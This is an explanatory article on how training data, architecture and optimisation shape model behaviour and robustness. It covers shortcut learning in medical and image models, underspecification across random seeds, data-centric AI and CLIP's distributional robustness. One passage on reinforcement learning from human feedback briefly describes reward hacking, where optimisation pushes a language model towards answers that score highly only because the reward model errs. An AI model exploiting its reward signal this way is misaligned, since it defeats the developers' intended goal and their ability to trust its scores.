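# How training data shapes black-box models, and how to build machine-learning pipelines for robustness

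## Black-box models, training data and robustness

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its rules from examples instead of from a programmer. The rules might distinguish healthy lungs from diseased ones or predict the next word in a text. Developers choose a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and run a procedure that adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit the examples, which are called the training data. Large models have billions of weights, and a person who inspects them cannot readily tell what rules the procedure has arrived at. Such a model is called a black box because people can observe its outputs but mostly cannot see the reasons for them.

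People can inspect training examples, such as X-rays, web pages and answers to questions, so these are a natural place to look when a model does something nobody asked for. Training examples also affect robustness, a model's ability to maintain its performance when conditions change. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes a program that graded eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, as well as certified ophthalmologists did. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the photographs because the clinics were poorly lit.

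### How developers fit a model

Suppose a hospital wants a program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its developers collect $n$ past images and attach to each a label, 1 for pneumonia and 0 for none. They also choose a loss, a number that grows the further an output lies from the right answer. For a model that puts out probabilities, a common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. A correct label at 90% costs about 0.1, and a correct label at 10% costs about 2.3, so confident mistakes are expensive. Training then means looking for the weights with the lowest average loss over the examples, a principle with the name empirical risk minimisation:

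$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th image, $y_i$ is its label, $\theta$ denotes all the weights, $f_{\theta}(x_i)$ is the model's output on that image with those weights, and $L$ is the loss. The sum divided by $n$ is the average loss, "arg min" means "the value of $\theta$ that makes this smallest", and $\hat{\theta}$ is that value. In practice, developers start from random weights and use a small batch of examples to compute which way to change each weight to lower the loss. They change the weights slightly in that direction and repeat the process, often millions of times. For a large network, this finds a low average loss, but not necessarily the lowest.

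The hospital cares about next year's patients. Their average loss is the expected value $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}[L(f_\theta(x),y)]$, where $P$ is the distribution that future cases come from. Nobody can compute this value, so developers use the average over past examples instead (hence "empirical"). They hold some data back to check how good this substitute is. Freiesleben and Grote describe the usual split into training data for fitting the weights, validation data for choosing settings such as the size of the steps, and test data for a final estimate of the error. The estimate is only good for new cases that resemble the old ones. Freiesleben and Grote point out that developers mostly justify this assumption with knowledge of the field, since a statistical check on data as complicated as images requires enormous samples.

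The formula contains no term for what the developers intended. If every pneumonia image came from one ward and carried that ward's stamp, a model that relied on the stamp would get as low a loss as one that relied on the lungs. A feature like the stamp, which is predictive in training but useless later, is called a shortcut. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) also stresses underspecification, which means that many settings of the weights can reach a similarly low loss but solve the task in different ways internally and behave differently on inputs unlike the training data. The data therefore narrow the set of possible solutions, and other factors (the architecture, the optimiser and the random starting point) determine which of the remaining ones training reaches. Much of the dispute about data is over how much they leave undetermined.

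### What language models learn from

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), given the text so far. Developers build one in stages, each using its own kind of data.

Pretraining data is a huge general corpus that includes web pages, books and computer code. It needs no human labels, because the next token serves as the label, and the loss is the same negative logarithm as before. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of document, including kinds nobody would want from an assistant. Fine-tuning data is much smaller and consists of examples, typically an instruction with a good response. Training continues on these examples with the same loss, and the model shifts from continuing documents towards answering requests. Preference data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a judgement about which is better.

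The standard way to use preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers update the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, leaves out the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. In reinforcement learning, the reward can also come from a program, such as one that runs the model's code and checks whether it passes its tests.

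In empirical risk minimisation, the training examples are fixed before training starts, whereas in reinforcement learning the model produces much of the text it learns from, so the data change with every update. The prompts and a score come from outside. *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* quotes a passage that explains a known hazard of this shift: a reward model with a low average error is reliable only in the regions its training data covered well, and optimising against it can push the language model out of those regions, towards answers that score highly because the reward model is wrong about them.

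Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treat instruction tuning, human feedback and direct preference optimisation as ways of modifying the effective data distribution a model is trained on. This is a defensible but broad use of the word "data". If a reward function counts as data, the claim that data determines behaviour becomes easier to defend but less informative.

### Two senses of "black box"

People use "black box" both for models whose weights are hidden and for models whose weights nobody understands, and a model can fit one description without the other. A bank's credit score may rest on ten coefficients that any statistician could easily explain, and be a black box to the applicant only because the bank keeps them secret. With a language model whose weights are published, anyone can download the weights and still not know why the model gave a particular answer. To outsiders, most commercial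 frontier models are black boxes in both senses.

Disclosure would end the secrecy around black-box models, but reducing their opacity takes research. Some of that research has had results, so opacity is a matter of degree. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite work that located "circuits", parts of a network that carry out an identifiable task such as working out which person in a sentence is the indirect object. Secrecy also extends to the data. Oala, Maskey and colleagues (2023), in *DMLR*, observe that the advances of the 2010s typically relied on open datasets, while companies now routinely keep the data behind frontier models closed. Outsiders who suspect that a model's odd behaviour comes from its training data often can't inspect that data to check.

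In security research, a "black-box attack" is one where the attacker doesn't have the model's weights and can only send inputs and read outputs. These attacks can still work because an input that fools one model often fools another.

### Kinds of robustness

"Robust" on its own is an incomplete description. Freiesleben and Grote propose a definition with four slots: a target that should stay stable (usually performance in use), a modifier that changes (say, the X-ray machine), a domain of changes under consideration, and a tolerance. Writing $T$ for the target, $M$ for the modifier, $D_M$ for the domain and $\alpha_T$ for the tolerance, the target is robust if

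$$d_T\big(T,\; T \mid do(M)=m\big) \le \alpha_T \quad \text{for all } m \in D_M$$

where $d_T$ measures how far the target has moved and $do(M)=m$ means that someone sets the modifier to $m$. In words: for every change on the list, performance moves by no more than the tolerance. A tool for clinical decisions needs a tighter tolerance than a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

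Most work on robustness considers one of four modifiers. One is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A new camera or a new patient population will cause a shift, and so will changes over time. For example, a dry cough and a lost sense of smell were clear signs of COVID-19 in 2020 but weaker ones by the end of 2022. The model can also cause the shift itself. If a hospital uses predictions of severe disease to decide whom to treat first, some high-risk patients may go elsewhere, and the model is then used on a different population from the one it was built for.

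A model can perform poorly on a subgroup even when the data distribution has not shifted. For example, on a test set of 1,000 images, a model might be right on 95% of the 900 images from scanner A but only 60% of the 100 from scanner B. Its overall accuracy would be 91.5%, far above the 60% on its worst subgroup. Worst-subgroup accuracy also helps predict how the model will perform if the mix of scanners changes. If the hospital bought more B scanners until the mix was even, overall accuracy would drop to 77.5% without any change to the model.

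Ordinary problems such as blur, sensor noise, bad compression or a smudge on the lens can corrupt a model's inputs. In a deliberate attack, someone searches for the change that most increases the model's loss. For a disturbance $\delta$ added to an input $x$, robustness to corruption concerns the average loss over random disturbances, $\mathbb{E}_{\delta}[L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)]$, whereas robustness to attack concerns the worst case within some size limit $\epsilon$, $\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)$. A model can withstand heavy random noise and still fail on a far smaller disturbance that an attacker chose. Freiesleben and Grote mention harmless-looking changes to photographs of moles that made a classifier report malignant tumours with high confidence. Attackers can also tamper with the training data beforehand, which is called data poisoning.

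The literature does not distinguish these kinds of robustness very carefully. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a workshop paper on 36 vision models, lists random perturbations, image corruptions and changes of artistic style among its "black-box attack" categories. These involve no adversary, so they count as corruption and distribution shift under the distinctions above. The labels matter because robustness to one kind of change does not guarantee robustness to another. Freiesleben and Grote report that even defences against deliberate attacks tend to work only against certain attacks and may reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

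### Data-centric AI

If a model performs badly, its developers can change the model or the data. For a long time, most research changed the model, and researchers competed to fit the same dataset better. In 2021 Andrew Ng, founder of the Google Brain laboratory, began campaigning to shift the focus to the data. Ng (2021), in *Toward Systematic Data Engineering*, defines data-centric AI as "systematically engineering the data needed to build successful AI systems". He contrasts this with a model-centric approach, which tunes architectures while holding the data fixed. Lecture notes for an MIT course, *Data-Centric AI vs. Model-Centric AI*, describe the model-centric task as finding the best model for a given dataset, and the data-centric task as finding the best dataset for a given model.

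Ng's competition of that year put this reversal into practice. His letter announcing it, *Ready, Set, Improve the Data!* (2021), presents a noisy collection of handwritten Roman numerals. The organisers fixed the model, and between 17 June and 4 September, according to Analytics India Magazine, entrants submitted improved versions of the dataset instead of code. His favourite industrial example, from a 2021 keynote that Scale AI published, also involves correcting data. A steel plant had struggled for many months with a system for spotting defects. One of Ng's colleagues noticed that two people were labelling the images by different conventions and got them to agree on one, and the plant resolved the problem in two days. This is a single anecdote, told by the head of Landing AI, a company that was building a platform for this kind of work.

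Part of Ng's case concerned industries with little data. MIT Sloan's *Why it's time for 'data-centric artificial intelligence'* reports an example from one of his talks, in which a factory may have produced only 50 defective phones, so 50 consistent labels are very useful. This idea differs from both "more data is better" and being "data-driven". *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (Zha, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) notes that being data-driven means using data to guide development that may still centre on the model.

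The name caught on quickly, and NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, hosted a workshop on data-centric AI in December 2021. The practice was much older. Statisticians had long studied active learning, or choosing which examples to label next, and computer vision researchers routinely used data augmentation, or adding altered copies of existing examples. Oala and colleagues trace the literal idea of "data-centricity" to around the time of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits derived from forms that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology distributed in the early 1990s. *The Principles of Data-Centric AI* (Jarrahi, Memariani and Guha, 2022) credits Ng's campaign with the flurry of attention and calls the idea a culmination of earlier work on data quality. Ng writes that he and other practitioners had engineered data by hand for decades without the language to explain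 what they were doing.

Most people in this movement still want to work on models as well as data. The MIT notes recommend alternating between the two by training a baseline model, using it to find faults in the data, fixing them, and then trying other models on the improved data.

### Does the data decide everything, or only most things?

Data-centric AI is advice about where to focus effort. It rests on a claim about why models behave as they do, which has a strong and a weak form.

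The strong form of the claim is that data alone determines a model's behaviour. James Betker argues for it in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (2023), a short blog post he wrote after working at OpenAI for almost a year and training many generative models. He reports that models trained on the same dataset for long enough converge, and that even large image generators of quite different design produce the same images. He writes that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else." The post describes an impression from many training runs and gives no measurements. Betker also limits the claim to models with "enough weights and training time". This condition makes the claim more plausible and harder to refute, because a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that the models were too small or the training too short.

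According to the weak form, among models with similar architecture and ample compute, most differences in behaviour come from differences in data. A few exceptions do not refute this, since the claim is about most differences, not all. Testing it requires comparing how much behaviour changes when developers change the data with how much it changes when they keep the data fixed and change something else. Famous successes often don't allow this comparison. Zha and colleagues cite GPT-3, which differed little in architecture from its predecessor GPT-2 and had a far larger, high-quality training set. But GPT-3 also had many more weights, so the example cannot show how much of the improvement came from the data.

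If two sufficiently large models were trained for long enough on the same dataset and still behaved differently, that would be evidence against the strong form. The weak form could still be true if changing the dataset changed behaviour much more. Each experiment in the following sections therefore needs to be weighed against both forms.

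## How a correlation in the data becomes the model's rule

Suppose a developer trains a network to tell cows from camels, using 1,000 photographs with equal numbers of each. Cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand, so the background matches the animal in 950 of the photographs. A rule based on the background alone (grass means cow, sand means camel) is therefore right 95% of the time. A rule based on the animal's shape is right 90% of the time on any background, because some of the animals are distant or half hidden. If the two rules err independently, the photographs divide up like this:

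| | Shape rule right | Shape rule wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches | 855 | 95 |
| Background does not match | 45 | 5 |

Training minimizes average loss, so it favors the background rule, which is right on 95% of these photographs, over the shape rule, which is right on 90%. The developer then releases the classifier to people who photograph animals in zoos and on farms, where backgrounds match only half the time. The background rule's accuracy falls to 50%, while the shape rule's stays at 90%. Testing on photographs held back from the original collection would not have revealed the problem, because the background rule is right on 95% of those too.

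The background rule's accuracy equals the match rate, so it wins in training only while that rate is above the competing rule's 90%. Adding just 56 photographs of camels on grass or cows on sand, a small case of rebalancing, would bring the match rate slightly below 90% (950 matches out of 1,056) without any change to the network.

A real network can use both features at once. The best combination weights each feature by the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$ for the background and $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ for the shape. The two disagree on 140 of the 1,000 photographs. The background has the larger weight, so it decides those cases, and the combined model makes the same decisions as the background rule alone. If the background's match rate is below 90%, the shape has the larger weight. But the background's weight stays above zero until the match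 rate falls to 50%, so it can still change the decision when the shape is hard to make out.

Relying on a feature like this background is called shortcut learning, and it also happens outside images. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) trained a model to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a given mathematical function, using statistics of the function's values. Both algorithms use only the order of those values, so stretching the values without reordering them cannot affect which algorithm wins, but it changes many of the statistics. On stretched test problems, the model's $R^2$, the share of variation its predictions account for, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to statistics that stretching doesn't change scored 0.45 on both versions. This is an unusually clean demonstration because the right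 answers stayed the same. The ordinary test alone would have favoured the first model, even though it did worse on the stretched problems.

### Why a better feature can lose

In the invented example, the background was the better predictor on the training photographs. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that networks also rely on a simple feature when a more informative one is available but harder to learn. Researchers call this simplicity bias. A feature is "simple", roughly, if small adjustments to the weights are enough to capture it. The average colour of the bottom half of a photograph is simple in this sense, unlike the outline of a camel.

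Once a network has learned an easy but imperfect feature, the training examples pull it much less strongly towards a better one. Suppose the shape now predicts the correct label in all 1,000 photographs, while the background still does so in 950. Under the logarithmic loss, each example's pull on the weights is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. At the start, $p$ is about 0.5 for every photograph, so the total pull towards the shape is about 500. The network learns the background first because it is easy. If it uses only the background, it does best with 95% confidence. Its background weight then stops changing, because the 950 matching photographs pull it up by $950 \times 0.05 = 47.5$ and the 50 counterexamples pull it down by $50 \times 0.95 = 47.5$. All 1,000 photographs still pull towards the shape, but the total pull is now 95.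 It would be about 20 if 1% of the photographs were counterexamples, and about 2 if 0.1% were.

So the network learns the better feature slowly, and training may end before it has learned it. A large network that sees the same photographs many times can also memorise the 50 exceptions individually, which removes the remaining training signal towards the better feature.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) proves part of this for a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the small-batch procedure described earlier. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two numbers, +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. Neither of these numbers predicts the label on its own. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label with probability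 $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the share of counterexamples. The remaining numbers are noise. Only the XOR rule is always right, so it has the lowest loss. Each batch contains fresh examples, so memorising exceptions plays no part.

Earlier work had established roughly how many examples such a network needs to learn XOR without a shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that when the shortcut is present and counterexamples are very rare, that number is not enough. With probability at least $1-d^{-C}$, for a large constant $C$, the trained network satisfies

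$$\text{Acc}_{\text{maj}} \ge 1 - d^{-C}, \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{min}} \le d^{-C}$$

where the majority (maj) are the inputs on which the shortcut agrees with the label and the minority (min) are the others. As the inputs get longer, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and to 0% on the minority, which is worse than guessing.

The proof tracks the weights through training. In a very short opening phase, the signs of the two layers' weights line up, and the shortcut's weight then grows exponentially. The XOR feature grows at a similar rate, but the shortcut starts out ahead by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. In the last and longest phase, the network is already confident on the majority, so the shortcut grows more slowly, but it is large enough to suppress the XOR feature's growth exponentially.

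"Very rare" means that $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$. If the share of counterexamples stays constant, the theorem does not apply, and the outlook improves. In simulations with $d=100$ and a large enough $\lambda$, several neurons picked up the XOR feature around step 500. An idealised calculation for one neuron puts the XOR feature's growth rate, once the shortcut has settled, at

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

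The factor $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$ is the same quantity as the 95 in 1,000 in the cows and camels example. By this formula, the XOR feature grows about three times as fast with 5% counterexamples as with 1%, and about twenty times as fast as with 0.1%. Networks that did learn XOR still kept the shortcut in a separate group of neurons. These results are for a network far smaller than any in production. The theorem shows that ordinary training can miss a perfect rule, but not how often this happens.

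### Hospitals as a shortcut

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes an early medical case. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network at Indiana University. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The researchers trained the same kind of neural network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, and used the Indiana images only for external testing. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

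| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The jointly trained model had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test images but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals taken separately. The pooled score is higher because it includes comparisons between a Mount Sinai image and an NIH image, and recognising the hospital is usually enough to rank such a pair correctly. Zech and colleagues found that ranking the images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. A separate network correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner to mark left and right were a strong clue, but most regions of an image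 were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To test whether the gap in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. Every set had 5% pneumonia overall, and only the split of cases between the two hospitals varied. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out images with the same mix and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the AUC was 0.899 on held-out images and 0.641 on those from Indiana. The architecture, training procedure and number of images were the same throughout, so this is good evidence that the mix of cases made the network rely on which hospital an image came from.

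The evidence about performance at outside hospitals is weaker. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730. The labelling method for Mount Sinai also counted possible pneumonia more liberally than the other methods did. The jointly trained model in the first experiment had the highest Indiana score of the three even with the shortcut, so pooling the hospitals may have improved the model somewhat while making it look much better than it was.

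A model trained and tested within one hospital could still learn to predict disease from where an X-ray was taken. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished inpatient from emergency X-rays without error on the test images, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers learned only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different makers and that the emergency images were stored with their colours inverted.

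Later papers list more medical shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) mentions the maker of an MRI scanner, surgeons' ink marks in photographs of skin, and chest drains on X-rays. Doctors use chest drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a network that detects drains finds patients who already have a diagnosis. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) adds demographic imbalances and hospital workflows.

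The problem also affects foundation models, large networks that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 pathology foundation models on 99,392 image patches from 34 medical centres. Several models grouped the patches more by centre than by biology. When the testers made centres correlate with labels, greater access to technical cues was associated with more errors.

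The same review cautions that even if the hospital can be predicted from a model's internal representation, the model may not use it for diagnosis. By that standard, the 99.95% in the 2018 study would prove little on its own, and the stronger evidence is the experiment with varied pneumonia rates. Patients at different hospitals can also differ in how ill they are. One way to rule out such differences is to compare images of the same tissue. The review reports a method that aligned a model's representations of the same specimens from different scanners. The AUC for a prediction about EGFR, a gene involved in cancer, rose from 0.738 to 0.768, and variability between scanners fell from 0.389 to 0.121.

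### Which camera took the picture

Ordinary photographs carry similar traces. An earlier study had shown that many vision encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use) register how an image was compressed and what camera took it, even though people can't see these traces. In August 2026, Stojnić and colleagues investigated why, and their explanation is that camera settings correlate with subject matter. For example, photographs with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, so a trace of the lens helps to predict the caption.

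They tested this on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They defined 22 settings for JPEG compression and assigned one at random to each class of object. They then recompressed every image, using its class's setting with probability $p$ and a random setting otherwise, and trained a network on each version, changing only the data. As $p$ rose, the JPEG setting became easier to identify from the network's representations, and compression interfered more with recognising objects. At high values of $p$, accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images with the same artificial link between class and compression setting. The effect also spread to traces they had not manipulated, such as those of resizing and the make of the camera.

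At $p=0$, when compression was unrelated to the class, the JPEG setting was almost undetectable in the network's representations. It was easier to detect after training on unmodified ImageNet, which suggests that compression and class are already somewhat correlated there.

Stojnić and colleagues found a similar but less regular pattern with captioned web images. They drew three subsets of 6.4 million images from Re-LAION-2B, with associations between topic and camera settings of 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The strongest association consistently interfered most with recognition, but the strength of the association was less clearly related to how well the camera settings could be predicted from the representations. This is the cow and camel problem with camera settings in place of the background, and a developer would not discover it by looking through the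 photographs.

### When the data leave the rule open

In the experiments so far, changing the data changed the model's behaviour. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues instead retrained models on the same data to see whether their behaviour stayed the same.

They distinguish two reasons why models fail under shift. In a structural failure, a model needs the shortcut to get the best score on the training distribution, as with cows and camels at a match rate of 95%, so identically trained models should all have the same defect. In underspecification, described earlier, several rules are equally good and training returns one of them. At a match rate of exactly 90%, the background rule and the shape rule would tie, and the photographs would give no reason to pick either.

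Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. The pair $\beta=0.5$ and $D=4$ gives growth of 0.25 a day, and so does the pair $\beta=0.35$ and $D=10$, so they fit the early case counts equally well. But in the standard epidemic model, the first pair leads to a peak with about 15% of the population infected at once, and the second to about 36%. The starting point of the fitting procedure determines which forecast the model gives.

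D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random parts of training. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

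The same thing happened with medical and language models. The performance of ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The team also pretrained BERT, an early language model, five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. They then measured the correlation between each model's association of professions with women or men and US employment statistics. It ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while scores on the sentence similarity task stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. Random differences in training therefore had a large effect on how much a model relied on gender stereotypes.

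Some variation between seeds does not reflect a real difference between models. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 networks with different seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and scored each on two halves of the test set. Among fully trained networks, the quarter that scored best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 percentage points, so their good scores were almost entirely luck with particular test images. Jordan found that seeds did make a real difference when training was unstable or when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data. This agrees with the ResNet-50 result that retraining hardly affects accuracy on the training distribution but can change it a good deal on other data.

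A bad training run can also look like a difference in how a model treats different groups. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of language models that process speech, the gap between accents varied a lot from seed to seed. But it had a correlation of 0.94 with the overall error rate, so most of the variation came from some seeds being worse for everyone. The gap between genders had a correlation of 0.004 with the overall error rate, so overall accuracy cannot explain its variation. In both cases, one training run is weak evidence of a gap between groups. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) makes a similar point about medical imaging, where variation between seeds means more evidence is needed to claim that one model beats another.

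### What this leaves to architecture and optimisation

Taken literally, the strong claim that a model's behaviour comes only from its dataset is false, because the 50 image classifiers had the same data and behaved differently on corrupted images. D'Amour and colleagues also found this variation in a larger network that had first trained on a much bigger collection, JFT-300M. Across 30 fine-tuning runs from the same starting checkpoint, its results had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 points on images with altered contrast. The larger network still had the problem, which weakens the earlier objection that the models were too small, although these models date from 2020 and much larger ones could behave differently.

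The order of the training examples can affect how well a model generalises. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) fine-tuned pretrained networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, varying only the grouping and order of the examples between runs. In the two setups that generalised best, one or two runs out of five did much worse than the rest on all three unfamiliar kinds of image. Another possible reply is to count order as part of the data. That saves the claim but makes it less useful, because someone who assembles a dataset doesn't usually choose its order. It also doesn't cover random starting weights, which nobody could count as data.

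Architecture and optimisation also affect which features are easy to learn. In the XOR proof, the perfect rule fitted the training data better than the shortcut did, but the network still relied on the shortcut because of how gradient descent changes its weights. Stojnić and colleagues randomly changed colours, blurred images and converted some to grey during training, which reduced sensitivity to camera traces without new photographs. They also report less sensitivity in the DINO family of encoders, which learn by matching altered views of the same image instead of predicting labels or captions.

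Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, studied where in a network shortcuts arise. They added a shortcut to ordinary training images, such as a small handwritten digit that matched the class, and trained some blocks of layers on clean images and others on the altered ones. No single block accounted for the damage. Early layers mostly encoded the shortcut, and later layers mostly lost the features that worked on clean images. In fine-tuned networks, the dataset and the architecture explained 87.0% of the variation in where the shortcut was encoded. The frequency of the shortcut and the optimiser explained 62.3% of the variation in where the useful features were lost. These figures describe where the effect occurs, not how large it is, but they are a reason to doubt that one fix will suit every network.

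The weak claim, that most differences in behaviour come from data, has more support. Moving pneumonia cases between two hospitals raised the AUC on held-out images from 0.739 to 0.899 with the network unchanged, a far bigger effect than reseeding usually has on an ordinary test score. Reseeding matters more for performance under shift, as the range of 0.3 to 0.7 in BERT's gender correlations shows. The largest difference in D'Amour and colleagues' image experiments was in accuracy on pixelated images, which was 19.7% for ResNet-50 and 55.5% for a larger network. Because the larger network was also trained on more data, this result doesn't show whether data or architecture mattered more.

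## How the sources and coverage of a dataset affect robustness

Comparing the robustness of two models is hard when one is better overall. Suppose model A recognises 60% of photographs and 45% of sketches of the same objects, while model B recognises 80% and 62%. Model B's accuracy drops more on sketches (18 percentage points against 15), but it still recognises more of them. Judging whether B's training made it more robust requires knowing how well models that recognise 80% of photographs usually do on sketches.

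### Effective robustness

Effective robustness is a model's accuracy under a shift beyond what its accuracy on the original test predicts. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, explain how to read it off a plot. Each model is a point, with its accuracy on the original test on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the shifted test on the vertical axis. Models trained on ImageNet mostly fall along one line, because a model that does better on ImageNet usually does better on the shifted test too. Researchers fit a baseline function $\beta$ to these models, and the effective robustness of a new model $f$ is its height above the line:

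$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{original}}(f)\big)$$

One such shifted test is ImageNetV2. Researchers collected new photographs for it by nearly the same procedure as for the original test. People do equally well on both, but most ImageNet models score about 12 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2. A typical model with 75% on ImageNet would therefore score about 63% on ImageNetV2. If another model scored 75% on ImageNet but 69% on ImageNetV2, its effective robustness would be 6 points.

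A model can have high effective robustness and still be inaccurate. A program that guesses at random is equally inaccurate on both tests, so its accuracy doesn't fall under the shift. Replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses can raise its effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on both tests.

### Why CLIP was unusually robust

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on 400 million images and their captions from the web. One network turns images into lists of numbers, and another does the same for text. Training uses a contrastive loss, which pulls the lists for an image and its own caption together and pushes those for mismatched pairs apart. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. Its accuracy was only about 6 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, a level of effective robustness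 that years of work on training methods had not achieved there. It also had high effective robustness on sketches, artworks and objects photographed from odd angles.

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so its success alone could not show which difference mattered. OpenAI's experiments had already indicated that architecture and model size did not matter. Fang and colleagues considered five other candidates: the size of the training set, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts at test time, the contrastive loss and the training distribution.

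The evidence on dataset size comes from earlier work, in which researchers trained models on random subsets of a dataset. This changes the amount of data but not the distribution. Smaller training sets lowered accuracy on both tests, but the models stayed on the same line relating the two accuracies, so their effective robustness did not change.

To test whether training on captions explains CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. They traced 463,622 ImageNet photographs back to Flickr and recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that users had written. They then trained one kind of model on the images with captions, as in CLIP, and another on the same images with class labels. At a given ImageNet accuracy, both kinds had roughly the same accuracy under distribution shift, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

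The best caption-trained model, however, scored only 31.5% on ImageNet, and captions might help only at a much larger scale. Fang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the text half of OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from the 400 million pairs. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

They also tried the reverse, keeping a diverse set of images and removing nearly all the language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images, because training CLIP on it does produce effective robustness. First they trained a network on the images alone with SimCLR, a method that matches altered copies of the same picture. Then they fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. They assigned these labels with a plain text search, without a language model. The classifier's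 effective robustness was similar to that of CLIP trained on the same collection. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP.

The choice of prompt also did not explain the result, even across more than a hundred variations. Some variations raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as mixing in random guesses would. The contrastive loss did not explain the result either, since several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet gave little or no effective robustness.

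The remaining candidate was the training distribution, and models trained on YFCC did consistently have higher effective robustness than models trained on ImageNet. Testing factors one at a time can miss a combined effect, such as captions helping only when the images are diverse. The SimCLR experiment makes such an effect unlikely, because it got nearly the same result from diverse images with almost no language. Captions still helped indirectly by letting developers collect varied images without paying anyone to label them.

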